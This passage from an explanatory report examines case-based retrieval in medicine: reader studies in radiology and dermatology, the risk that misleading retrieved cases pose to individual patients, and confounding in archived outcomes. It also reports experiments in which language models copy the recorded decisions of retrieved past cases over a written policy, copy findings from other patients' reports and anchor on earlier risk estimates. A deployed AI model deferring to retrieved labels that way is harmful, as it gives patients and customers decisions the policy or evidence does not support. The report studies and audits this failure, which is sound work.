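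In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (2025), Rumberger, Lim and colleagues describe a better-balanced study at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Thirty-six radiologists, most with little or no experience of the eye socket, each read eight MRI scans, four with the search available and four without. Half had the search for the first four scans and half for the last four, so practice could not favour either condition. They could use Google, Radiopaedia and a paid reference service throughout. A specialist, who did not know which readings had used the search, marked a diagnosis correct if it would have led to the right treatment.

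The radiologists were right in 91 of 144 readings without the search (63.2%) and 106 of 144 with it (73.6%, p = 0.049). Reading time hardly changed. This study probably gives the best single estimate of how much retrieval helps non-specialists, although the improvement barely reached statistical significance and several authors may later license the software commercially.

The abstract reports larger gains because it groups the readings by the sources radiologists actually used. Accuracy was 55.9% with ordinary sources only, 70.6% with the search only, and 83.3% with both. These figures have the same problem as the Viennese ones. Without the search, radiologists consulted nothing in 43 of the 144 readings, usually because they recognised the disease at once, and they were right in about 80% of those. With the search available, they consulted nothing in only 11 readings. Some easy scans therefore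 ended up in the "search only" group and raised its score.

### Similar images against probabilities

Skin cancer is the other main area where researchers have tested this. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023), Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues had one experienced dermatologist and eight residents in Zurich each sort 100 images of skin lesions into seven categories. After a day's break, the readers sorted the same images again, this time turned upside down and shown next to the six most similar archive images with their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 85%. Readers mistook other lesions for melanoma 81 times, down from 171, and missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21. All the authors worked at hospitals, universities or a public research institute.

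No group looked twice without the search, so some of the improvement could come from the second look. The test images also came from the same public collection as the archive, which makes the search easier than it would be with images from a new clinic's camera and patients.

In 2020 Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler led a far larger experiment, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, with 302 readers from 41 countries. Just over half were fully qualified dermatologists. Each reader diagnosed an image first without help, then with one of three kinds of help from the same neural network: a probability for each of the seven categories, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar images with known diagnoses.

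Seeing the seven probabilities raised readers' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither the similar images nor the single probability raised it. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on.

The 23-point gain in Zurich is hard to reconcile with the lack of gain in the larger experiment, since both used the same seven categories. The Zurich search was probably more accurate. If its readers had copied the most common diagnosis among the six images, they would have scored 89%, higher than they actually did. Readers in the larger experiment also seem to have lost interest in the images. Tschandl and colleagues don't rule out that a different display of similar cases would work, but theirs is the only one of these experiments that compared retrieval with another way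 of presenting the same model's output, and retrieval did worse.

### What an average can hide

All these figures are averages over scans where the search found the right disease and scans where it did not. Suppose the radiologists at the woman's hospital read 100 scans of kidney tumours, first alone and then with five retrieved cases for each. For 80 of the tumours, most of the retrieved cases have the right diagnosis, and for the other 20, most have the wrong one.

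| Retrieved cases | Scans | Correct alone | Correct with the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the right diagnosis | 80 | 50 | 68 |
| Mostly the wrong diagnosis | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| **All** | **100** | **62** | **72** |

Accuracy for the second group of patients has dropped from 60% to 20%, even though the hospital could truthfully report an overall gain of 10 points. If the woman's tumour is benign, she is in that group, because four of her five retrieved cases are cancers. The group also includes other patients who look unlike most of the archive, so the harm would fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people.

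The overall gain also depends on how often the search is wrong. In this example, readers gain 22.5 points when the retrieved cases are mostly right and lose 40 when they are mostly wrong. The two cancel out when the search is wrong for 36% of patients:

22.5 × 0.64 = 40 × 0.36 = 14.4

If the same software were wrong more often than that at another hospital, installing it would make the radiologists there less accurate, even if they behaved exactly like those in the original study.

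The Essen researchers recognised that similar-looking cases with a different diagnosis could draw a resident away from the right answer. They concluded that this had no major impact because every resident's average score improved, but the example shows why that doesn't follow. Rumberger and colleagues state that they did not evaluate the effect of confusing or irrelevant results. They report that accuracy with the search was higher for 21 of their 48 scans, the same for 18 and lower for 9. For three scans, it fell from two correct readers out of three to none. With only three readers in each condition, a few drops that large could be chance, but these three scans are the ones most worth examining.

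The other lung studies provide little evidence on this. Pogarell and colleagues report accuracy for all scans together. Böttcher and colleagues also measured how often the first result shared a visible pattern with the patch the reader had marked, but did not relate this to whether the reader's diagnosis was right. In their abstract, Choe and colleagues break the gain down by disease. The archived scans in the Viennese prototype had labels for patterns such as honeycombing but no confirmed diagnoses, so Röhrich and colleagues could not have made the comparison in this form.

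In the study by Gassner and colleagues, readers who saw the retrieved images corrected 224 wrong answers and abandoned 20 right ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the reader switched to the diagnosis shared by most of the retrieved images.

This could happen in relatively few readings, so 12 is a larger number than it seems beside 224. The most common retrieved diagnosis was wrong for about 11% of images, or about 97 of the 900 readings. If readers started with the right answer for 62% of those, as they did overall, they had about 60 right answers to lose and lost at least 12, or one in five. Where the most common retrieved diagnosis was right, they had about 500 right answers and lost at most 8. Lesions that the software gets wrong are probably harder for people too, so readers probably had fewer than 60 right answers to lose and lost a larger share of them. This is a rough estimate, but Gassner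 and colleagues could calculate the real figure from their existing data.

Researchers studying other kinds of AI help have reported separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, for example, people read X-rays with the help of heatmaps and a yes-or-no verdict from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong.

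Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice by altering the network's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The 155 readers in this test had a median gain of 9.5% with the real output and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered output. Experts were affected as well as beginners. Nobody ran the same test with misleading similar images, so the experiment can't show whether similar images, which helped less than the probabilities, would also have harmed less.

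In all the retrieval experiments, readers gave a diagnosis. Tumour boards want to use retrieval to choose a treatment after seeing what earlier patients received, and none of the experiments tested this.

### A matching example against a marked region

An experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, published in 2024, examined correct and incorrect advice separately. Half of the participants saw something very like a retrieved case, although the experiment did not use a search engine.

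The 220 participants were physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents. Each read eight chest X-rays online. For each case, they saw a short history, opened the X-ray and, when ready, received advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers described as an AI tool about as good as an expert. The researchers had actually prepared the advice in advance. It was right on six X-rays and wrong on two, chosen at random for each physician, and came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%.

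The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. One group saw boxes drawn on the patient's X-ray around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Physicians could then accept, edit or discard the advice.

| Advice | Correct with a matching example | Correct with a marked region |
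|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.3% (617 of 723) | 92.8% (541 of 583) |
| Wrong | 26.1% (62 of 238) | 23.6% (45 of 191) |

The marked region helped significantly more than the other explanation when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

These results don't support the idea that another patient's image misleads doctors more than a box on the X-ray, as one might expect because the image looks like independent evidence. Physicians shown the marked region also agreed with the advice faster than those shown an example, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust" and treat it as reliance without checking. But comparing two X-rays takes longer than looking at a box, so the slower agreement doesn't prove that physicians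 shown an example were more sceptical.

The physicians didn't seem to notice any of this. Their confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the advice did not differ significantly between the two explanations. So a hospital that asks its doctors which display they prefer may learn little about which one makes them more accurate.

About half of the marked region's overall advantage comes from two of the eight X-rays, one showing a hiatus hernia (where part of the stomach has moved up into the chest) and the other a rib fracture. When the advice was correct, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed the fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw an example. A fracture is small and in one place, so the box may have helped by showing physicians where to look, which another patient's X-ray doesn't do. If that explains the difference, examples may do better for diseases that spread through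 a whole organ, such as the scarring in the lung studies.

The effect of wrong advice also varied between X-rays. When the advice described a normal X-ray as pneumonia, 11 of 28 physicians shown an example read it correctly, compared with 6 of 28 shown boxes. When it called the rib fracture a nodule, the figures were 2 of 31 and 6 of 27. The study included only 429 readings with wrong advice, at most two per physician. A simple calculation that ignores repeated readings by the same physician puts the true difference in accuracy between about 6 percentage points in favour of boxes and about 11 in favour of examples. That range includes differences that would matter to patients, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an effect with wrong advice.

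No group read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused. Every group received an explanation with the advice, so it also can't show whether the example X-rays helped.

The experiment also differs from retrieval in how the examples were chosen. Three radiologists picked them by hand, using "classic" images where the AI's confidence was supposed to be high and subtler ones where it wasn't. Each example supported a diagnosis that the software had already named, so no physician saw one that pointed to a different diagnosis. A real search selects cases automatically. Some are poor matches, and the diagnoses can differ from case to case. The woman's doctors see a benign tumour in fifth place, which might make them doubt the four cancers above it.

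### Changing what the screen shows

The simplest remedy is to have the doctor record a diagnosis before opening the list of retrieved cases. This takes little effort and lets a hospital count how often the list changes an answer, and in which direction. But it does not remove the risk, since every reader in the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues gave a diagnosis first and wrong probabilities still made them less accurate. Recording a diagnosis first might reduce the harm, but none of these studies compared it with not recording one.

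Recording the doctor's confidence would also help. Readers in that experiment changed 15% of their diagnoses when they were confident, judging by how fast they had answered, and 38% when they were not. Confident experts gained nothing from the probabilities, and Tschandl and colleagues suggest that they should ignore the help or not use it at all. An experienced kidney radiologist who is sure of her reading may likewise do better not to open the list. This advice suits beginners less well, because they tended to accept the AI's suggestion when it contradicted their diagnosis, even if they had been confident.

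Another idea is to group the results by disease and show the closest case of each. The woman's radiologist would then see the best-matching cancer (0.93) beside the best-matching benign tumour (0.88). At present, the radiologist has to read past four cancers to reach the benign tumour. The Siemens software already works somewhat like this. The Essen version listed the eight most similar diseases with images of each, along with other diseases to consider. The Berlin search also sorted its results by disease.

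Those two products did well in their studies, but nobody has compared a grouped list with a plain one in the same readers, so the grouping may not have contributed to the results. Grouping also gives a rare disease as much of the screen as a common one, which could make the rare disease seem more likely than it is. The display would therefore also need to show how common each diagnosis is among patients like the woman.

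A third approach lets doctors refine the search themselves. Carrie Cai and colleagues built such tools for pathologists, and Tschandl and colleagues cite their work as showing that refinement improves users' experience and increases trust and usefulness. More trust is a benefit only if the results are reliable. Tschandl and colleagues also point out that readers who trust an AI enough to benefit from it are vulnerable to its mistakes.

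The lung studies also allowed some refinement. Readers in Erlangen could filter the results by features such as smoking or infection, but Pogarell and colleagues did not test the filters separately. At Emory, the first result had a matching pattern 78% of the time for the resident who usually marked several patches of lung, 70% for the resident who usually marked one, and 67% for an expert who always marked one. Böttcher and colleagues take this as a sign that marking more patches helps, but the scoring could also explain the difference. A result counted as accurate if it matched a pattern in any marked patch, and more patches usually contain more patterns.

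A radiologist who suspects cancer could keep refining the search until the results match her suspicion, and then treat the match as confirmation. Keeping the original results on the screen beside the refined ones would make this easier to spot.

Software could also point out when the retrieved cases disagree, for instance with a line above the woman's list reading "4 cancers, 1 benign; the benign case is closest in age and tumour size". Indirect evidence suggests that doctors would respond to it. Readers of the skin images were more likely to abandon their own diagnosis when the AI's top diagnosis had a much higher probability than theirs, so a list split three to two would probably sway them less than a unanimous one. However, agreement among the cases is only weak evidence for a diagnosis when one model has picked them all.

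Rumberger and colleagues propose three further measures but haven't tested them: a confidence score beside each retrieved image, guidance on interpreting the results, and a heatmap showing which parts of the scan made the images similar. The chest X-ray experiment is a reason to be careful with the heatmap, since marked regions led physicians to agree with the AI faster even when it was wrong. The confidence score also needs care, because stated confidence apparently affects specialists and non-specialists differently. When the AI's advice was right, marking the region worked better than showing the example among radiologists only if the stated confidence was low, and among other physicians only if it was high.

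Finally, the software could return nothing when no past case is close enough. None of these reader studies tested a search that could do this. It might be useful with the Siemens archive, which has no normal scans, so a search that starts from a healthy lung can only return cases of disease. The two residents at Emory recognised every normal scan on their own, but only four of the 28 patients had normal scans.

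A hospital could choose the cut-off by running the search on past patients and finding the score below which most results had the wrong diagnosis. The searches that returned nothing would often be for rare diseases, where doctors most want help. A cut-off on image similarity also wouldn't protect the woman, because all five of her cases score 0.88 or more even though the patients differ from her. If the software also required a similar age and tumour size, it would return only the 44-year-old woman with the benign tumour, and that single case could mislead her doctors just as easily in the other direction.

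## When a language model reads the retrieved cases first

In the reader studies, clinicians looked at the retrieved cases themselves. Some newer systems instead pass the cases to a language model, which writes a recommendation for the clinician to read. The cases can then influence the recommendation before any clinician has seen them.

*PACE-RAG* (2026) describes a system of this kind for choosing drugs. In its last stage, a language model receives the patient's state, a draft plan, the prescribing patterns found in similar past cases and the final list of drugs, then writes a summary for the attending physician with a reason for each drug. *MED-COPILOT* searches 36,000 cases. Half are intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and a simulator generated the other half, so some of the similar patients used for an answer may be simulated.

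At the woman's hospital, such a system might read all five cases and print one line advising her doctors to remove the kidney, the operation three of the five past patients had.

### The hot-water refund

Both the facts of a past case and the decision recorded for it could influence a model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. Their experiments covered refunds, warranties and insurance claims.

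In one request, a guest who booked five nights through Airbnb wants a refund because every shower turns cold after about ten minutes. The policy covers an advertised amenity that doesn't work but not a minor inconvenience, so the request could be approved or denied. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model, approved it in three of six attempts when given no past cases.

The researchers then added three past cases, each a near-copy of the request with a few details changed so that the policy called for denial. In one, the shower head only sprayed to one side. In another, the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. The model never approved the request in six attempts when all three cases were marked DENY, but approved it every time when the same cases were marked APPROVE. Yao and colleagues call this shift the label effect, which is the approval rate when the past cases are marked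 APPROVE minus the rate when they are marked DENY.

To isolate the effect of the facts, the recorded decisions were removed from the retrieved cases. The model then approved the request six times out of six when it appeared with three cases that deserved denial. It never approved the request when it appeared with three cases that deserved approval, including a winter stay with no hot water. The model apparently treated having ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience compared with having none. The facts contrast is the approval rate beside cases that deserve approval minus the rate beside cases that deserve denial, which here is −100 percentage points.

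The full experiment used 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of them without past cases.

| Past cases shown | Approval rate with DENY recorded | Approval rate with no decision recorded | Approval rate with APPROVE recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that deserve denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |
| Cases that deserve approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE adds 44.6 points in the first row and 33.6 in the second, so the average label effect is 39.1. The facts contrast, taken from the middle column of percentages, is about −24.

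### Seven models

Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to three Claude and three GPT models.

| Model | Label effect (points) | Facts contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |

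DeepSeek, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet followed the labels. For Terra, Sol and Opus, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. With a second set of near-copies, which changed only the detail that made each request a close call, Sol's decisions moved 7.9 points against the labels. An average near zero can also result from shifts in both directions. With the second set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

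The comparison between models isn't quite even, because the researchers picked requests on which DeepSeek's decisions varied. Without past cases, Sol matched the consensus of three human annotators in 94.9% of its decisions, so many of these requests may not have been borderline for Sol. Still, the facts alone shifted Sol's decisions by 27 points with the first set of near-copies and 41 points with the second.

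The facts contrast was negative in all six Claude and GPT models, with both sets. One explanation is that a model uses the cases that deserve approval to infer what the current request lacks. Another is that a model judges a request more strictly when it appears beside strong cases. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, past cases still affect the model's judgment after their recorded decisions are deleted.

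### Warnings and a working search

Telling the model to be careful helped somewhat. DeepSeek's label effect fell from 39.0 points to 21.8 with an added sentence saying that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria decide. A blunter instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it only to 29.1.

Yao and colleagues also let a keyword search choose three cases from a store of 780. When they flipped every stored decision, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the flipped labels. After they removed the near-copies of the request from the store, the rate still moved 15.6 points. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

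Even correctly labelled cases lowered agreement with the human annotators, by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol, compared with seeing no cases. A hospital that chose a large model and corrected the labels in its archive could therefore still get worse recommendations by adding retrieval. This result is less certain than the label effect because the annotators' answers were judgements on close calls.

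### From refunds to kidney tumours

The label effect would probably influence the model's answer about the woman only if her treatment were a close call for the model. It may well be, since she could reasonably choose either surveillance or removal of part of the kidney. However, the choice may not need to be very close. Yao and colleagues selected their requests using four attempts each, but 34 further attempts showed that most of the requests were not close calls. DeepSeek's label effect was about as large on those as on the rest.

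The retrieved patients would also have to resemble her closely. When the researchers substituted near-copies of a different request under the same policy, DeepSeek's label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which could be chance. The retrieved men in their sixties and seventies with 5 cm tumours are more like that different request than near-copies of her case. Filtering by age, sex and tumour size makes the cases more relevant, but it could also make the model more likely to copy their treatments.

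Finally, a recorded treatment would have to influence the model in the same way as a recorded refund decision. A refund request has two possible answers, and a written policy outranks past decisions. But a kidney tumour has several possible treatments, and where no guideline settles the choice, what earlier doctors did is some evidence. A label effect of zero is therefore the right target only where the guideline gives a clear answer.

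Contrast with the facts of the retrieved cases could also affect the model's judgement. A tumour of 2.1 cm might seem trivial next to three of about 5 cm, and the model might lean towards surveillance even though all three men had surgery. The woman's tumour might instead seem large if the retrieved cases had several tiny ones.

### Experiments with patients' records

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* comes closest to a clinical test of this. In it, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predicted whether patients with one of 11 cancers would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. When the model had only the patient's discharge summary, its area under the curve averaged 0.858. Adding five similar patients and their outcomes lowered it to 0.818, and adding five random patients lowered it to 0.809. A larger model also did worse when given past patients.

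The researchers then shuffled the outcomes among the five similar patients, and the ranking hardly changed. The outcomes may still have influenced the ranking, because shuffling keeps the number of deaths the same, and for 48% of the patients all five similar patients had the same outcome, so the input did not change.

The number of deaths among the five retrieved patients seems to have had a considerable influence on the language model's answers. In a statistical model of those answers, it had a weight of 0.43, compared with 0.55 for the language model's own reading of the discharge summary. Part of the 0.43 could reflect real similarity between the patients. But the number of deaths still had a weight of 0.17 when the five patients were chosen at random and their outcomes carried no information about the patient being assessed. The longer input may also explain some of the lost accuracy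 in ranking, since the five extra notes made it about six times as long.

A hospital could easily mistake the effect of reading similar patients' cases for an improvement, because the share of correct predictions rose from 75.1% to 82.8%. It rose because the model predicted death for 18% of patients instead of 36%, and only 16% died. Predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for 83.6% of patients.

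In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, an old general-purpose model, write reports for 100 chest X-rays. They scored the findings from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed and invented ones. The model scored 0.201 with no retrieved reports, 0.402 with the three most similar reports, and 0.043 when those were replaced with reports chosen to describe different diseases.

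Even the similar reports caused errors. In 76% of the X-rays, the draft included a finding that appeared in another patient's report but not in the patient's own. Coincidence would account for about 18%. LLaVA-1.5 also copied text word for word, including one person's thyroid goitre and another's missing breast. These errors were no less common among the closest matches, so a cut-off on the similarity score wouldn't have prevented them. A specialised model might copy less, because LLaVA-1.5 missed most findings whatever the input and so had few of its own to include.

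Neither experiment changed the treatment recorded for a retrieved patient and left everything else alone. No published clinical experiment appears to have done so.

### Earlier assessments as anchors

A retrieved record may include an estimate of the patient's risk, and software that follows one patient over time may feed its last answer back into the model. Either can anchor the model's judgment, much as earlier estimates anchor doctors' judgments.

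Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how an earlier risk estimate affects a model's judgment, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. They gave Qwen3-8B a patient's recent measurements and an earlier risk estimate, and asked it for the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. With the measurements unchanged, raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average, about a third of the 80-point change. In a second group of patients, where the model estimated the chance of needing drugs to support blood pressure, the rise was 24.5 points.

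Two prompts meant to weaken the pull of the earlier estimate reduced it by an average of only 1.4 and 1.3 points. The first required the model to assess the current evidence before considering the earlier estimate, and the second warned that the earlier estimate might be inaccurate or outdated. Neither made the model's estimates more accurate, and the warning slightly increased the average error.

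A check outside the model worked better. Zeng and Zhang kept an updated estimate only if the patient's breathing measurements had clearly moved in the same direction as the update. Otherwise they used the one the model had made without the earlier estimate. Among predictions whose accuracy changed, the share that got worse fell from 60.4% to 46.9%, but the rule kept only 5.6% of the updated estimates.

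The model predicted ventilation barely better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.545, so the retrieved cases might influence a more accurate model less. Zeng and Zhang tested the remedies only on Qwen3-8B.

Models also differ in how often they correct their initial diagnostic errors. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right at the end. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Anchoring is only part of the explanation, because the last round required a more specific diagnosis and the models requested only about a quarter of the information then available.

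A clinician's opinion can influence a model too, according to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). This complicates the advice that doctors should record a diagnosis before they see the retrieved cases. If the software passes that diagnosis to the model, the recommendation may repeat the doctor's first guess, and the doctor may mistake it for a second opinion.

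### Whether the doctor catches the error

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw the answers and cited sources of a model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When physicians thought none of the cited sources supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The physicians judged the support themselves, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. Still, three past patients who had their kidneys removed would look like good support for removing the woman's, even if the model had recommended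 the operation because of those same patients.

### Swapping treatments in the archive

A hospital could adapt Yao and colleagues' proposed audit to measure how much recorded treatments change its own software's output. The hospital should run the audit on a copy of the archive so that no false treatment enters a real record.

1. Run the model many times, without retrieved cases, on past patients with small kidney tumours. Keep those for whom it sometimes recommends surveillance and sometimes surgery.
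2. Let the software retrieve its usual five cases for each patient, and save them.
3. Run the model with every recorded treatment in those cases changed to surveillance, then with every one changed to removal of the whole kidney, and then with the treatments deleted.
4. Repeat the two swaps with five random patients in place of the retrieved ones.

The results might look like this invented example:

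| Cases shown to the model | Surveillance recommended |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Retrieved, all marked surveillance | 68% |
| Retrieved, all marked whole removal | 30% |
| Retrieved, treatments deleted | 41% |
| Random, all marked surveillance | 57% |
| Random, all marked whole removal | 46% |

The label effect is 68 − 30 = 38 points. Random patients produce an effect of 11 points, although they have no particular bearing on the decision. Even with their treatments deleted, the cases lower the surveillance rate by 9 points, so hiding the treatments would not remove the cases' influence. To measure the facts contrast, the hospital would need two sets of cases without treatments, one of patients clearly suited to surveillance and one of patients clearly suited to surgery.

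The swap is harder with patients than with refunds, because a patient's record can mention a treatment in many places. If staff change a man's treatment field to "surveillance", his record may still contain an operation note, a pathology report and a letter about his remaining kidney. The audit will work best on short structured summaries, where staff can change every mention.

Specialists should also mark the patients for whom the guideline gives a clear answer, because any sizeable label effect for them is a fault. For the other patients, the audit measures how much a recommendation depends on earlier doctors' choices, which matters for a system such as HemaGuide that can draw on past tumour-board discussions. The hospital would have to repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model, since label effects differed widely even between models from the same company.

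The hospital could test the effect of outcomes in the same way, by changing "well at 3 years" to "died at 3 years" for the man at the top of the woman's list and running the model again. If the model then recommends surgery less often, its advice depends partly on that one man's outcome.

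## Why a recorded outcome does not show that a treatment worked

The 68-year-old man at the top of the woman's list was well three years after surgeons removed one of his kidneys. His record can't show whether the operation helped him, because nobody knows how he would have done without it.

A treatment effect is the difference between a patient's outcome under one treatment and the outcome the same patient would have had under another:

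effect of A compared with B = outcome under A − outcome under B

Doctors see only what happened after the treatment they gave. Even a perfect record of one patient doesn't include what would have happened without that treatment.

Researchers deal with this problem by comparing groups. If two groups are alike in everything else that affects the outcome, and one receives treatment A while the other receives treatment B, the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first under B. A randomised trial makes the groups alike on average, even in characteristics nobody measured. In a hospital archive, doctors and patients chose the treatments, often for reasons that also affect the outcome.

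### A treatment that looks better but is worse

Confounding by indication is the distortion caused by doctors choosing treatments according to how ill or fit patients are. Suppose an archive holds the records of 200 patients with the same disease. Treatment A is a demanding operation, so doctors mostly offered it to fit patients. Treatment B is gentler, and most of the frail patients had it.

| | Survived under A | Survived under B |
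|---|---|---|
| Fit patients | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Frail patients | 10 of 20 (50%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| **All** | **82 of 100 (82%)** | **63 of 100 (63%)** |

B did better than A by five points among both the fit and the frail patients. A looks much better overall only because 80 of its 100 patients were fit, and fit patients usually survived under either treatment. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

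To adjust for fitness, a researcher calculates what survival would have been if both treatments had gone to the same mix of patients. Half of the 200 patients are fit and half are frail, so each half gets a weight of 0.5:

A: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

B: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% = 75%

B is now 5 points ahead, whereas A was 19 points ahead before the adjustment.

Closer matching on scans would not have revealed this. Even if all 200 patients had identical-looking tumours, the totals would still be 82% and 63%, because a fit person and a frail person can have the same tumour. An abdominal scan does show some signs of frailty, such as lost muscle, but an embedding trained on tumours is unlikely to preserve them. Training the model on outcomes, as Wang and colleagues suggest, might bring fit patients closer together, but only if something in their data reflects fitness.

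Adjustment has the same limit. Suppose doctors had noted frailty for only half of the frail patients in each group, so the rest were recorded as fit. The same calculation would then give 77% for A and 65% for B. Even after adjusting for fitness, the researcher would still recommend the worse treatment.

Confounding can also make a good treatment look bad. Doctors often keep the strongest drug for the sickest patients, who then do worse than patients on a weaker one.

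All five people on the woman's list had surgery, so surgeons had judged them fit enough for it, and that selection partly explains their good outcomes. Tumour size also differed between the operations. The woman who was well five years after losing part of a kidney had a 3.0 cm tumour, while the men who lost a whole kidney had tumours of about 5 or 6 cm. If she did better than they did, the reason might be the operation or the smaller tumour.

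### Lost patients, waiting times and old operations

The man in third place has no record after four months. He may have moved away, died at home or felt too well to come back. Suppose the archive holds 100 patients like him, and 54 of the 60 with a record at three years were well. The software could display "90% well at 3 years", which is accurate for those 60. The figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the other 40 were well, to 94%, if all of them were.

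Pooling records helps a little, because a patient who disappears from one hospital's records may appear in another's. Epic Cosmos links a patient's records across the hospitals that contribute to it. In *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*, Howat, Martell and colleagues (2026), a team of Epic staff and outside clinicians, report that these records do not typically include deaths outside hospital or whether patients took their prescriptions. About 39% of patients have at least five years of data, but this counts the time between a patient's first and last contact with any contributing hospital, so it would include a man with six years of visits before his operation and one month afterwards.

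Another error arises because patients must live long enough to receive a treatment. Suppose an operation has a six-month waiting list and no effect. A hundred patients join the list, and another hundred choose not to. In each group, 10 die in the first six months and 18 more die within five years, leaving 72 alive. The archive records the treatment each patient actually had, so it counts the 10 who died waiting as patients without an operation.

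Operation: 72 of 90 alive = 80%

No operation: 72 of 110 alive = 65%

A useless operation appears to raise survival by 15 percentage points. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because nobody in the operation group could have died while waiting for surgery. The bias would be small in the woman's case, since few people with a 2.1 cm kidney tumour die within months. It matters more in advanced cancer, where anyone on a third treatment has already survived the first two. The Stanford tumour-board search reduces the problem by scoring patients on the course of their treatment so far.

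Outcomes also take time to collect, so the oldest treatments have the longest follow-up. The woman who was well at five years had her operation at least five years ago, and surgeons may have changed their technique since. A treatment introduced last year has no five-year outcomes. If the software put patients with long follow-up first, it would also put older treatments first. The woman's list may already be weighted towards older treatments, since the European guideline now favours a smaller operation for tumours like the three men's.

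### Five successes out of five

Even without any of these errors, five patients are too few to establish how often a treatment works. Suppose all five retrieved patients had the same treatment and did well. If the true success rate were 48%, five patients in a row would still do well about one time in forty:

0.48 × 0.48 × 0.48 × 0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 0.025

If all five of five cases are successes, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 48% to 100%. The lower limit is 48% because, at that rate, five successes in five cases would occur about one time in forty, the usual cutoff at each end of the interval.

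The woman's list contains less than that, because only three of the five patients have a recorded outcome beyond four months. All three were well, which is compatible with a true rate of good outcomes as low as 29%. Two of the three had the whole kidney removed, and for that operation alone the lower limit is 16%.

Telling two good treatments apart takes far more patients. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 95% survival.

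Adding patients reduces random error, but it doesn't remove confounding. If the archive in the first example held 2 million people in the same proportions, A would still lead by 82% to 63%, and the narrow margin of error would make the wrong answer look certain. Howat and colleagues warn of this "big data paradox" in Cosmos. Their example is a statistically significant rise in some illness that actually reflects a change in how hospitals bill.

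### The lupus decision and the Green Button

Doctors at Stanford tried treating a patient on the basis of past records before any software existed for the purpose. Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011. The patient was a girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. She was losing large amounts of protein through her kidneys, her pancreas was inflamed, and her blood contained antibodies associated with clotting. Her doctors had to decide whether to give her an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. According to *Proactive identification of rare diseases*, neither guidelines nor published studies covered her situation.

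The doctors searched the text of their hospital's records for similar children and then read the relevant parts by hand. According to *Dynamic Clinical Data Mining*, they found that children with lupus had more clots if they had these risk factors. The doctors then started the drug.

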